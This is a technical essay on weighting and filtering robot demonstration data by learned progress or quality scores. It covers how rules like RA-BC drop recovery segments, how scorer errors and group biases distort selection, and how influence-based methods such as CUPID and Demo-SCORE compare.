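Robots are more exposed to compounding error than language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like joint movements, a policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen to smooth, deterministic policies even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. For discrete choices such as tokens, the factor grows at most polynomially, and under some conditions it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

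Ways to avoid this problem, according to the same paper, include predicting several actions at a time and using expert data that are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) get that spread by adding random noise to the expert's movements during recording. The policy then learns from the expert's responses what to do in the directions where errors would otherwise grow. In one simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly.

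This is worrying for preference weighting, because a scorer that favors the neatest trajectories would tend to remove the spread. Hu and colleagues report a related problem with ordinary robot data. Even with more than 5,000 demonstrations, the best specialized policies put a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time, which they blame on a bias toward clean successes in the data. Some developers now collect recoveries on purpose. The dataset of Mao and colleagues has 972 episodes, 163 of which show corrections of errors. Preference weighting would waste this effort if it gave the most useful frames in such episodes a weight near zero.

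### A slip under a published rule

Chen, Yu and colleagues call their method reward-aligned behavior cloning, or RA-BC, and it produced the large gains in shirt folding mentioned earlier. For each training item, the rule takes the progress score at the current frame and the score 25 actions later, which is 0.83 seconds at 30 frames a second. If r is the later score minus the earlier one, the weight is

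1 if r is above 0.01

the value on their clipped linear ramp if r is between 0 and 0.01

0 if r is negative

The ramp runs, as before, from two standard deviations below the average r to two above. Under the full rule, the weight drops abruptly to zero when r is negative. If the average and standard deviation of r are equal, the weight drops from 0.25 for a segment with no progress to zero for one that loses even a slight amount.

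Suppose an operator is folding a sleeve and progress rises by 0.015 a second. At time zero the sleeve starts to slide out of the gripper, and progress falls by 0.015 in half a second. The operator spends the next second opening the gripper, backing off and laying the sleeve flat, and progress falls by another 0.01. At 1.5 seconds the operator starts a new grasp, and progress again rises by 0.015 a second.

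With a step of 25 frames, the weight is zero from 0.6 seconds before the slip begins until 1.0 second after. That period includes some correct folding, the entire slip and the first half of the retreat. The second half of the retreat keeps some weight because the new grasp has recovered the lost progress by the end of the step. So the policy gets examples of how to finish a retreat, but none that start just after the sleeve has slid out of the gripper, when the policy should let go.

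The step length makes a big difference:

| Time between the two scores | Period with zero weight | Slip removed | Retreat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (0.03 s) | 0 to 1.5 s | All | All |
| 25 frames (0.83 s) | −0.6 to 1.0 s | All | First half |
| 75 frames (2.5 s) | −1.4 to 0.2 s | Less than half | None |

The period with zero weight is about equally long in each row, but a longer step moves it earlier. A step of 75 frames keeps the whole retreat, but it also keeps more than half of the slip and discards over a second of good folding.

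This is an inference from the published rule and a made-up progress curve, and it assumes that the scorer detects the slip. Measuring how much recovery data RA-BC removes would require running the audit on real recordings.

Other rules would treat the same slip differently. *Grana* (2026) compares scores one action step apart, as in the first row, and converts the change into a high, intermediate or low weight. *WARP-RM* (2026) measures how fast progress is changing at the last frame of a one-second segment. Ignoring the averaging it applies to its speed estimates, this rule would remove the slip but keep the entire retreat in the example, because every segment that starts during the retreat ends during the new grasp. If the retreat lasted two seconds, the rule would also remove its first half.

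*PhysVAM* (2026) gives segments that lose progress its minimum weight of 1 and gives the others more, up to 4. If every recovery frame had a weight of 1 and the rest averaged 2, recovery's share of the total weight would fall from 2% to 1%, a much smaller loss than the fall to 0.25% above.

### The slip itself should go

A good defense of RA-BC is that its rule removes the slip, which a robot shouldn't copy, as well as the retreat. Plain behavior cloning would train on both.

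Experiments by Qin and colleagues support this reply. They compared scorers on four real robot tasks, using recordings that contained mistakes and retries. People marked the bad actions in a separate set of recordings. An ordinary progress scorer gave those actions an average weight of 0.54, and a scorer trained to notice retries gave them 0.11. In 80 attempts per condition, policies succeeded 41% of the time without weighting, 63% with the progress scorer and 80% with the scorer trained to notice retries.

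But the better scorer also treats the retreat differently. It learned from its training data that value is lowest when a correction starts and higher before and after. It therefore counts the retreat as an improvement from the first frame, even though the robot is moving away from the finished task. If the progress curve in the example reached its low point at 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5, the 25-frame rule would keep the whole retreat and still drop the start of the slip. We can't tell from the success rates how much of the gain came from removing mistakes and how much from keeping corrections. Qin and colleagues also caution that some retries, such as exploratory ones and failed corrections, don't fit the pattern.

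Mistakes are easier to separate from their corrections in text. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains a language model on solutions that start wrong and then recover. The wrong part stays in the input as context, but only the recovery tokens count toward the loss. The robot equivalent would be to give the slip zero weight and the retreat full weight.

Removing the mistake may not even be necessary. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) pretrained models on synthetic grade-school math solutions in which errors were followed by corrections. These models did better than models trained on the same amount of error-free data, and they rarely made mistakes, even when the training data had a high error rate. A robot can't take back a movement as easily as a model can correct a line of arithmetic, so removing slips still makes sense in robotics. But a rule based on progress alone also removes the retreat,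 because neither a slip nor a retreat makes progress.

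## What happens to the scorer's mistakes?

A scorer can measure progress accurately and still rank a useful regrasp low. Scorers also make plain mistakes, overrating some examples and underrating others, and these mistakes don't cancel out when a developer selects by score. An example can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, so overrated examples are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

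### High scores are partly luck

Suppose an example's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, and that quality and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring 10% of examples have a mean score of about 1.755 × 1.414 = 2.48.

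The top-scoring 10% of examples have a lower average quality than their scores indicate. Let r be the scorer's reliability, the variance of quality divided by the variance of scores, which is 1/2 here. For normal distributions, examples with score s have an average quality of r · s. The top 10% has a mean quality of 1.24, and the other 1.24 of its mean score is error.

| Examples kept | Mean score | Mean true quality | Mean true quality with a perfect scorer |
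|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |

Selection still helps, since 1.24 is far above the overall average of 0, but the developer will get only half the improvement that the scores indicate. The same factor applies to exponential weighting and to any other rule that depends only on the score, because every such rule averages r · s with different weights.

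Statisticians call this regression to the mean, or the winner's curse when the option that looked best turns out worse than it looked. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in language models that rewrite their own instructions. The model writes four new versions, and the system picks the one that scores best on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average version was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. Multiplying the measured advantages by an estimate of r cut the error in their average from 5 percentage points to 0.6 or less.

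Multiplying every score by r doesn't change the order of the examples, so a top-10% cut keeps the same ones. With exponential weighting, multiplying by r has the same effect as raising the temperature from β to β/r. If r is 1/2, a developer who chose β on the assumption that the scores were perfect should therefore double β.

A better scorer would improve the selection itself. Averaging four scorers with independent errors raises r to 0.8 and the mean quality of the top 10% to 1.57. Scorers trained on the same labels probably share many errors, so averaging them would help less.

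### When a few errors are enormous

Suppose a scorer is exact for 99% of clips, but a glitch adds 10 points to a random 1%, perhaps because a reflection looks like a finished fold. Quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as before. The top 10% by score contains the glitched clips and the best of the rest, and its mean quality is 1.62. The top 1% contains only glitched clips, so tightening the cut to 1% lowers mean quality to 0, the same as in the full dataset.

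*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Errors are heavy-tailed if their extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then as the cutoff rises, the mean quality of the examples above it falls back to the mean of the whole dataset, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error on an example of ordinary quality. If the errors instead have light enough tails, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, mean quality keeps rising with the cutoff.

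Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty that justifies exponential weighting. Kwa and colleagues show that a model can then reach any average score by producing rare outputs with enormous scores, while staying arbitrarily close to the original distribution and being no better than before.

In weighted training data, the scorer's mistake gives a few examples almost all the weight. With β = 1, a glitched clip weighs 22,000 times as much as an ordinary clip of the same quality, and the glitched 1% has more than 99% of the total weight. Better clips within that 1% still get more weight, so average quality does rise, but the glitch cuts the effective sample size by a factor of about 99. A developer who computes Kish's formula or looks at the largest weights would notice this, but not if they used a cutoff, because every clip above the cutoff has the same weight.

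Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models for language. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. That is reassuring, but light tails are enough only if the scorer's errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. In their counterexample, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad examples, but its errors on mediocre ones average zero with a standard deviation of 2. Among examples that score above 4, the mediocre ones outnumber the excellent ones by more than 500 to 1.

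### Errors that hit one group

Unlike random errors, systematic errors affect the same kind of example every time. Suppose a scorer rates a small group of demonstrations, such as those with dark shirts, one standard deviation too low at equal quality. A top-10% cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the overall mean but 2.28 above this group's mean. Only 1.1% of the group passes, about a ninth of the overall rate. With a top-1% cutoff, the group passes at a twenty-third of the overall rate.

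Exponential weighting is gentler than a cutoff, because lowering a score by δ multiplies the weight by exp(−δ/β), however high the score was. The table compares exponential weights with a cutoff that leaves the same effective amount of data. In it, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and the last two columns give the group's share of the total weight as a percentage of what it would be without the bias.

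| σ/β | Effective data left | Group's share, exponential weights | Group's share, cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 52% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 14% | 5% |

At σ/β = 1, both methods raise the average score by about the same amount, but the group keeps 50% more weight under exponential weighting than under the other method. The temperature still matters more than the choice of method.

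Real group biases are harder to measure than this one. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 reward models the same texts in White Mainstream English and in African American Language. On machine-translated texts, all 17 scored the African American Language version lower. The average gap was 0.44 to 1.03 times the standard deviation of the gaps, not of the scores as above. The models also matched the recorded preferences less often on these texts, by an average of 4 percentage points. On pairs written by people, however, only six models favored White Mainstream English. The other eleven favored African American Language, though the difference was not statistically significant for two of them. Some of the first result may therefore be a penalty for awkward machine translation.

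*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that ten newer reward models had a small dialect bias whose direction depended on the task. On average, they favored the standard dialect in algorithm problems and the African American dialect in logic and planning problems. Adding a constant to one group's scores wouldn't fix this bias, so a developer would have to check it for the scorer and kind of data in use.

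### Why more data doesn't cure it

Collecting more demonstrations does not reduce the group's disadvantage and can increase it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 demonstrations, 200 of them from the underrated group, and trains on the top 1,000. About 2 of those 1,000 come from the group, compared with about 20 if there were no bias. The developer then collects ten times as many demonstrations, in the same proportions, but can still train on only 1,000. The cutoff is now the top 1%, and on average fewer than one of the group's 2,000 demonstrations is selected.

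More labels reduce the scorer's random errors, but if the labels are biased, the scorer also learns to reproduce that bias more faithfully. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example of a related problem, in which a model of the wrong form learns from unlimited data. Its average error on past data can be arbitrarily small, yet none of the improvement it predicts for its preferred choice is real. This happens because the model's highest prediction falls in the region where it is wrong, and that region makes up very little of the past data.

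### From a wrong score to a wrong action

Some mistakes in selected data do little harm. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, planted defects in 40% of the demonstrations for a simulated pick-and-place task and tested seven quality measures on them, most of them simple formulas. An outlier detector found one set of defects, made up of tremors and similar defects, almost perfectly. A policy trained on the data it selected succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 55% without selection and 72% with perfect selection.

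In the other set, the gripper opened while it was still carrying the object. A measure of smoothness scored the defective demonstration higher than a good one in about three of four comparisons. Training on the demonstrations it selected gave a success rate of 27%, compared with 36% without selection and 63% with perfect selection. The drop from 36% to 27% could be noise, since there were only three training runs. Bedi's explanation is that shaky movements average out over many demonstrations, while a wrong action that always comes at the same point does not. By the same reasoning, a scorer that lets through a random mix of flaws does less damage than one that repeatedly lets through the same flaw.

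Detecting the bad demonstrations wasn't enough either. Two measures detected the early release fairly well, but only one improved the policy much, to 48%, while the other reached 37%. Filtering with a measure that detects most of the defects can still remove good demonstrations that the policy needs.

Studies of other kinds of data have also found that high-scoring examples are not always useful for training. *CUPID* (2025), a study of data selection for robots, reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes produce worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026), which studies synthetic text for African languages with little data, recommends measuring both the judged quality of a selected set and the performance of a model trained on it. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a language model that grades other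 models' answers, found that selection by a reward model beat random selection of the same size clearly on some datasets and much less on others. Comparing against a random selection of the same size is an easy way to test whether the scores help.

### Robot scorers compared with human judges

*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often robot scorers are wrong. It tested three reward models that represent common ways of building a scorer. ReWiND learned from successful demonstrations and artificial failures made by altering those demonstrations. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to rate video frames in shuffled order. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned mostly on progress labels.

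The test data came from RoboArena, a project in which people run policies on real robots and grade each attempt from 0 to 100. The data covered 723 tasks, with two to six attempts each, of seven types: picking and placing, pushing and pulling, opening and closing, stacking, reorienting objects, pouring, and using tools. For each pair of attempts with different human grades, Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order as the grades did. Random guessing would match the human order half the time.

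On picking and placing, the three models matched the human order in 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell as the tasks got harder, to between 60% and about 65% for reorienting and pouring, and between 52% and 62% for tool use. The figures for pouring and tool use are less certain because they come from only 30 and 47 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing.

If quality and error are normal and independent, we can convert these rates into reliabilities. The scorer with r = 1/2 would rank 75% of pairs correctly, about the same as these models on picking and placing. Agreement of 62% corresponds to a reliability of 0.14. Selecting the top 10% with such a scorer would give a mean quality of 0.65, instead of the 1.24 from the scorer with r = 1/2. At 52% agreement, reliability is close to zero, so selection is nearly random.

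The models systematically gave high rewards to attempts that people marked down for being unsafe, sloppy or only superficially successful. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Because these errors favor attempts that look like progress, a policy trained on the highest-scoring attempts would also learn to hit the bowl.

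Tian and colleagues think the models misjudge these attempts because they were trained on too few real failures. They argue that the lack of touch or force sensors is not the cause, since people can judge the attempts well without such signals.

To test this, they put examples of failure into GVL's prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Descriptions together with video frames of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, but not on tool use. Also including a reward for each moment of the failed attempt produced the largest gains, raising accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. These rewards did not already exist, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of rewards that ranked the pair as people had.

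These results support the diagnosis, but the examples came from the same tasks that GVL then judged. So the results don't show that a scorer could recognize failures in a task where it has seen none.

### The missing failures

Tian and colleagues trace the shortage of failures to imitation learning. Developers want policies to copy expert demonstrations, so they filter failures out of robot datasets. Scorers trained on these datasets have little chance to learn what failure looks like. Preference weighting could create a feedback loop, because a developer who used such a scorer to select the next dataset would let through the failures it overrates.

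A failed attempt that is bad for the policy can still be useful for training the scorer, so a developer can give it zero weight in policy training without deleting it. Tian and colleagues ask companies and laboratories to keep and release the failures that already occur in their work. The *ROBOMETER* experiments support this idea. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that adding failed attempts to the training data made their scorer better at telling success from failure.

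Newer scorers are better in some ways. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. For each of three strong scorers, the top-ranked tenth of attempts contained about twice the share of fully completed tasks that a random selection would. But some other scorers gave false credit when the robot made the right motions without the right effect, or put an object in the wrong place. Three of them scored at least half of these failures as high as a typical success.

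Scores for single moments were much less reliable than scores for whole attempts. No scorer consistently detected when a robot lost progress, and nearly two thirds of the scorers tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on most attempts where the two diverged. Qin and colleagues found the same weakness around mistakes. ROBOMETER distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with 96% accuracy on their tasks, but it scored the state before a mistake higher than the state where the correction began in only 9% of cases, so its score usually rose while the operator was making the mistake.

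This weakens the case for weighting short segments. Segment weights preserve more effective data than weights on whole trajectories, but this helps little if the segment scores are wrong. With current scorers, a developer may have to choose between scoring whole trajectories, which is fairly reliable but discards good segments along with bad ones, and scoring segments, which is more precise but produces more errors.

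### Giving uncertain scores less weight

One remedy is to give uncertain scores less weight. A developer can train several scorers, measure how much their scores for each example vary, and subtract some multiple of that variation from the average score. This would catch an error that only one scorer makes.

But scorers are usually least certain about rare behavior, because their training data contains few examples of it. Suppose a score has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of similar clips in the scorer's training data. With 100 clean folds and 4 regrasps, the standard errors are 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting two standard errors to correct for random error introduces a systematic error against regrasps, because it lowers a fold's score by 0.2 and a regrasp's by 1.0. Regrasps that are just as good as the folds then score 0.8 standard deviations lower, and a top-10%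 cut keeps 1.9% of them.

Pulling uncertain scores toward the average is milder. A score that carries no information moves all the way to the average, and with exponential weights at σ/β = 1, that example gets 61% of the average weight. Under a top-10% cut it would get no weight, because an average score falls below the cutoff.

Checking for disagreement among scorers can also miss the errors that matter most. Scorers that were all trained on successes may all give a failure a high score, and Tian and colleagues argue that a scorer's false-positive rate is extremely hard to calibrate without failures for comparison. None of the 27 scorers tested by Liang, Lin and colleagues could indicate that there was too little evidence for a score. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the scorers that compared pairs of images still reported progress.

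The developer could instead send the uncertain clips to people for labeling and leave the clips' weights unchanged until the labels are ready. These clips are likely to include many rare behaviors, so the labels would also give the scorer examples of what it scores least reliably.

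## What has weighting and filtering done to robot policies?

Imperfect scores can still improve a policy a great deal. The clearest example is a study by Chen, Yu and colleagues, who recorded 200 hours of people folding shirts by steering a pair of robot arms. They trained four policies from π0, an openly available general-purpose robot model. One learned from all 200 hours with equal weights, and another learned only from recordings of two minutes or less, about 20 hours in total. The other two learned from all 200 hours with RA-BC weights, one using scores from ReWiND, an existing progress model, and the other using scores from SARM, the researchers' own model.

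Each policy attempted each task 12 times, four times each with a red, a blue and a black shirt. All four policies took a shirt out of a box and put it on the table every time. The table below gives the number of successes on the two harder tasks after 20,000 and 40,000 training steps.

| Training data | Fold a flat shirt, 20,000 steps | Fold a flat shirt, 40,000 steps | Flatten and fold a crumpled shirt, 20,000 steps | Flatten and fold a crumpled shirt, 40,000 steps |
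|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two minutes or less | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| All, weighted with ReWiND | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| All, weighted with SARM | 7 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Throwing out 90% of the data by duration raised the policy's successes on flat shirts from 1 to 7, so even a crude filter can be much better than none. But it didn't help with crumpled shirts. Chen, Yu and colleagues think this is because duration doesn't identify the demonstrations that require judgment, such as deciding whether a shirt is flat enough to fold. The filter may also have removed the hardest cases. Every recording begins with a crumpled shirt, and badly crumpled ones take longer to flatten, so many of them were probably in the discarded recordings, which ran over two minutes.

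The quality of the scorer also mattered. In a separate test, each scorer sorted 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM got 35 right and ReWiND got 27. ReWiND's progress estimates also fluctuated on good human demonstrations, sometimes dropping sharply for no reason. RA-BC gives a segment zero weight if its progress falls, so these errors discard good folding more or less at random. Weighting with ReWiND still beat equal weights, but on flat shirts it did no better than the two-minute rule, which needs no scorer.

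### What 12 attempts can show

The study gives strong evidence that weighting with SARM beats equal weights on both tasks, and that it beats the duration filter on crumpled shirts. It doesn't establish that SARM beats the duration filter on flat ones. If two policies were equally good, a gap as large as 10 successes to 1 would come up less than once in 1,000 experiments, while a gap as large as 10 to 7 would come up in more than a third of them. The evidence for a difference between the two scorers is of intermediate strength. Over both tasks, SARM weights led to 18 successes in 24 attempts and ReWiND weights to 9, a gap that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

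These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. After 20,000 steps, the policy weighted with SARM flattened and folded the blue shirt in all four attempts and the black shirt in none. Twelve attempts with three shirts therefore contain less information than 12 attempts with 12 different shirts.

The researchers also trained only one policy per method. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change the success rate, and more attempts with the same policy wouldn't show by how much.

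There was also no policy trained on a random 20 hours of recordings. Such a policy would show how much of the duration filter's gain came from choosing fast recordings and how much from using a smaller set. The size of the set could matter because the training runs were short. At 32 examples per step, 40,000 steps use about 1.3 million examples. The full dataset has 21.6 million frames, so the policy given all of it trained on only about 6% of them. The 20-hour set has about 2.2 million frames, so its policy could have trained on more than half.

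This probably made weighting cheaper than it would be elsewhere. Losing effective sample size does little harm if the training run was going to use only a small part of the data anyway. With 50 demonstrations instead of 200 hours, the same weights could cost much more. On the other hand, a longer run might not have rescued the unweighted policies, since Chen, Yu and colleagues report that their training loss had leveled off. (The weighted policies leveled off at a lower loss, but that isn't surprising when the loss gives little or no weight to the poorest segments.)

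### Milder weights on smaller datasets

The TOPReward experiments used only 50 demonstrations per task. Chen, Harrison and colleagues first trained a policy on 200 hours of public recordings from one type of robot arm, then fine-tuned it separately for six tasks, with and without weights. They divided each task into subtasks and scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by the fraction of subtasks completed. The table shows the total scores for 10 attempts.

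| Task | Before fine-tuning | Equal weights | TOPReward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a toy car in a box | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stack a red cube on a green one | 1.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Put a pen into a cup | 1.67 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
| Place a doll in a box | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up a cube | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Put a cube in a cup | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The weighted policy scored higher than the equally weighted one on all six tasks, for a total of 40.7 out of 60 compared with 28.7. If weighting made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of it winning on every task. The difference on any single task, even 10 against 7, could easily be luck.

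These weights are much milder than RA-BC's. A step's weight is exp(0.2 × the change in score), capped at 2, so it never reaches zero. Pairing videos with the wrong instructions lowered the average score by about 3.4. A step that gained that much would have a weight of about 2, and one that lost that much about 0.5. If all weights stay in that range, the effective sample size can't fall below 64% of the actual size, and no behavior can lose more than three quarters of its share. So it seems possible to get a useful gain without giving any behavior a weight of zero, although nobody has compared mild and harsh weights on these six tasks.

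*Grana* assigns weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 to high, intermediate and low changes in progress. The researchers tested these weights on assembling a model airplane and a model car, which takes three to five minutes. They started with a policy that had learned from 20 demonstrations and succeeded a quarter of the time. In the first round, they used DAgger to collect and add 12 trajectories with an expert's corrections. In the second round, they replaced these with 12 successful runs by the best policy from the first round. The table gives successes in 12 attempts.

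| Round and task | Equal weights | Weights from Grana | Weights from SARM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, airplane | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| First, car | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Second, airplane | 6 | 9 | not tested |
| Second, car | 5 | 8 | not tested |

Each gain is only two or three more successes. Combined, the results are 31 successes against 21, each out of 48 attempts, which is suggestive but not conclusive. In the first round, the same weighting rule with scores from SARM2 did no better than equal weights. SARM2 estimated progress on these tasks less accurately than Grana, which fits the shirt-folding result that a poorer scorer brings a smaller gain.

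All 12 new runs in the second round were successes, so a filter that kept only successful runs would have kept them all. The gain therefore came from weighting actions within trajectories.

An example in the *Grana* paper also shows how three weight levels treat a slip. A robot drops a screw and spends the next 19 seconds fetching a drill, holding it to the empty hole, putting it back and reaching for the screw again. Then it picks up the screw and inserts it in about 10 seconds. The progress curve that Grana learns from falls to zero for this step at the drop, stays there during the 19 seconds and then rises. If the scorer reproduced the curve exactly, the published thresholds would give zero weight only to the moment of the drop. Everything after it would have a weight of 0.5, because progress never falls again and doesn't rise quite fast enough for full weight. The policy would learn from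 the recovery, which RA-BC might partly remove, but also from the pointless detour with the drill.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used their scorer, ROBOMETER, to search recordings of people steering two robot arms through a mixture of activities. The recordings had no activity labels. For a given instruction, they retrieved the 100 highest-scoring segments and fine-tuned a policy on them. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer, this policy succeeded 4.5 times as often on average as policies trained on segments from the best alternative method. The alternatives also found many segments of the right activity, but more of their segments showed failed or clumsy attempts. The ratio makes the improvement look larger than it was, because policies trained with the alternatives rarely succeeded. The experiment only compared ways of choosing 100 segments, so it doesn't show what a policy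 loses by ignoring the rest.

### Judging demonstrations by what the policy does with them

A progress scorer rates a recording by how it looks, but a recording that looks fine can still teach a robot something it can't do reliably. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who makes the robot pick up a spoon by the edge of the spoon's head. The demonstration succeeds, but when the policy imitates the grasp, the spoon is prone to slip out.

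Demo-SCORE uses a policy's successes and failures to decide which demonstrations to drop. The developer trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it at several points during training and records which runs succeed. A small neural network then learns to predict from the robot's own position readings whether a given moment comes from a successful run. The developer applies this network to the demonstrations and drops those whose average predicted chance of success is low.

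On four real tasks with 30 attempts each, this filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points. On a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the rate rose from 0% to 20%. For picking up a strawberry, the method mostly dropped demonstrations in which the gripper approached from above instead of the side. In one simulated task, it dropped between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. Every dropped demonstration had succeeded, so a filter that only removed failures would have kept them all.

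However, Demo-SCORE could give lower scores to demonstrations with good recoveries, because it labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the robot's attempts to regrasp. If slips are more common in failed runs, the network may learn that the positions typical of regrasping predict failure. Chen, Lessing and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn that their method may narrow the range of states the policy can handle. They recommend it for the last stage of training and not for pretraining, where a wider range of data may help.

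*CUPID* estimates the effect of each demonstration more directly, using influence functions, a statistical method for approximating how a trained model would change if one example had been given slightly more weight in training.

Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, the distance from a sleeve's cuff at which the gripper closes, and training sets it to the average of the demonstrated distances, 5 cm. Giving more weight to a demonstration at 8 cm moves the average toward 8. If the robot does better when it grips farther from the cuff, this demonstration has a positive influence on success, and one at 3 cm has a negative influence. The influence also depends on the other demonstrations. If the average were already 7 cm and the best distance were 6 cm, giving more weight to the demonstration at 8 cm would move the average away from the best distance and make the robot do worse. A preference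 score doesn't depend on the other demonstrations, because the scorer rates each one separately.

For a policy with millions of parameters, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Train the policy on all n demonstrations. Its parameters θ now minimize the average loss L, so the gradient ∇L is zero.
2. Add a small extra weight ε to one demonstration, whose own loss is ℓ. The parameters move to a new minimum, where ∇L + ε∇ℓ = 0. Differentiating this at ε = 0 shows how fast they move:

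   dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

   H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. It measures how firmly the whole dataset holds the parameters in place.
3. Run the policy, and count each success as R = 1 and each failure as R = −1. Let J be the average of R that the policy can expect. To estimate its gradient ∇J, take the gradient of log π(a′|s′) for every action a′ that the policy took in a state s′, add these up over each run, multiply each sum by that run's R, and average over the runs.
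4. Combine the two results. The influence of the demonstration on success is

   dJ/dε = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest influence and retrain. Removing one demonstration is like setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in J is −1/n times its influence.

The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute in full, so the researchers approximate it. Even then, the calculation takes about as much compute as training the policy. It also requires running the policy, but not many times, because it only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. The researchers used 25 runs per task on a real robot and 100 in simulation.

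### When the best-looking strategy is the wrong one

One of the CUPID experiments shows how a quality score can work against a behavior the robot needs. The task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the robot slid the bin into place, and in the other third it first picked the bin up and moved it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed.

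After selection with CUPID, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Two methods that included a measure of demonstration quality produced policies that kept sliding the bin. The pick-and-place demonstrations varied more from one to the next, so both methods rated them lower in quality. This happened even though one of the methods, an equal mix of CUPID's influence score and a quality score, had access to the same failed runs as CUPID.

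CUPID's test runs used the altered bin, so they included the situation in which the rarer behavior was necessary, which a developer's test runs might not include. Had the researchers tested only with an ordinary bin, sliding would presumably have worked, and nothing in the results would have led CUPID to favor the alternative. An influence score can likewise protect a recovery only if the test runs include slips and the policy's next actions determine whether some of those runs succeed.

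Other CUPID experiments suggest that how much data can safely be removed depends on the task. Each of the three simulated tasks had 300 demonstrations of mixed quality. For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. For a two-armed transport task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations beat an established policy with ten times as many parameters. But for fitting a square nut onto a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

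### Too many examples of the same moment

Selecting data by influence scores can also reduce coverage. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) scored individual moments of robot demonstrations by how much each would help a policy imitate a small set of good demonstrations. In their first experiments, the highest-scoring moments were often redundant. Grasping was heavily overrepresented, while reaching for the object and less common ways of succeeding were missing.

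This can happen because an influence score describes the effect of a small change to one example with everything else held fixed. If the policy needs to get better at grasping, a thousand similar grasps can all score highly, even if a hundred would be enough. *CUPID* has the same limitation, because it adds up the scores of demonstrations without accounting for overlap between them. The paper lists this as a problem for future work, especially when the selected set is large.

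Lee and colleagues made two changes. They compared each moment with the most similar moment in the good demonstrations, instead of averaging over all the moments, because a good example of grasping is little help in learning how to reach. They also averaged the scores within each trajectory and kept or dropped whole trajectories, so keeping a useful grasp also kept the reaching movement in the same trajectory.

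Lee and colleagues tested the method on 100 recordings of a robot trying to grasp a banana, 40 of which were failures. A policy trained on the 60 highest-scoring recordings succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 56.7% for the best competing selection method. Selecting single moments led to a lower success rate than selecting whole recordings. They didn't measure coverage, so the evidence that redundancy caused the difference is indirect.

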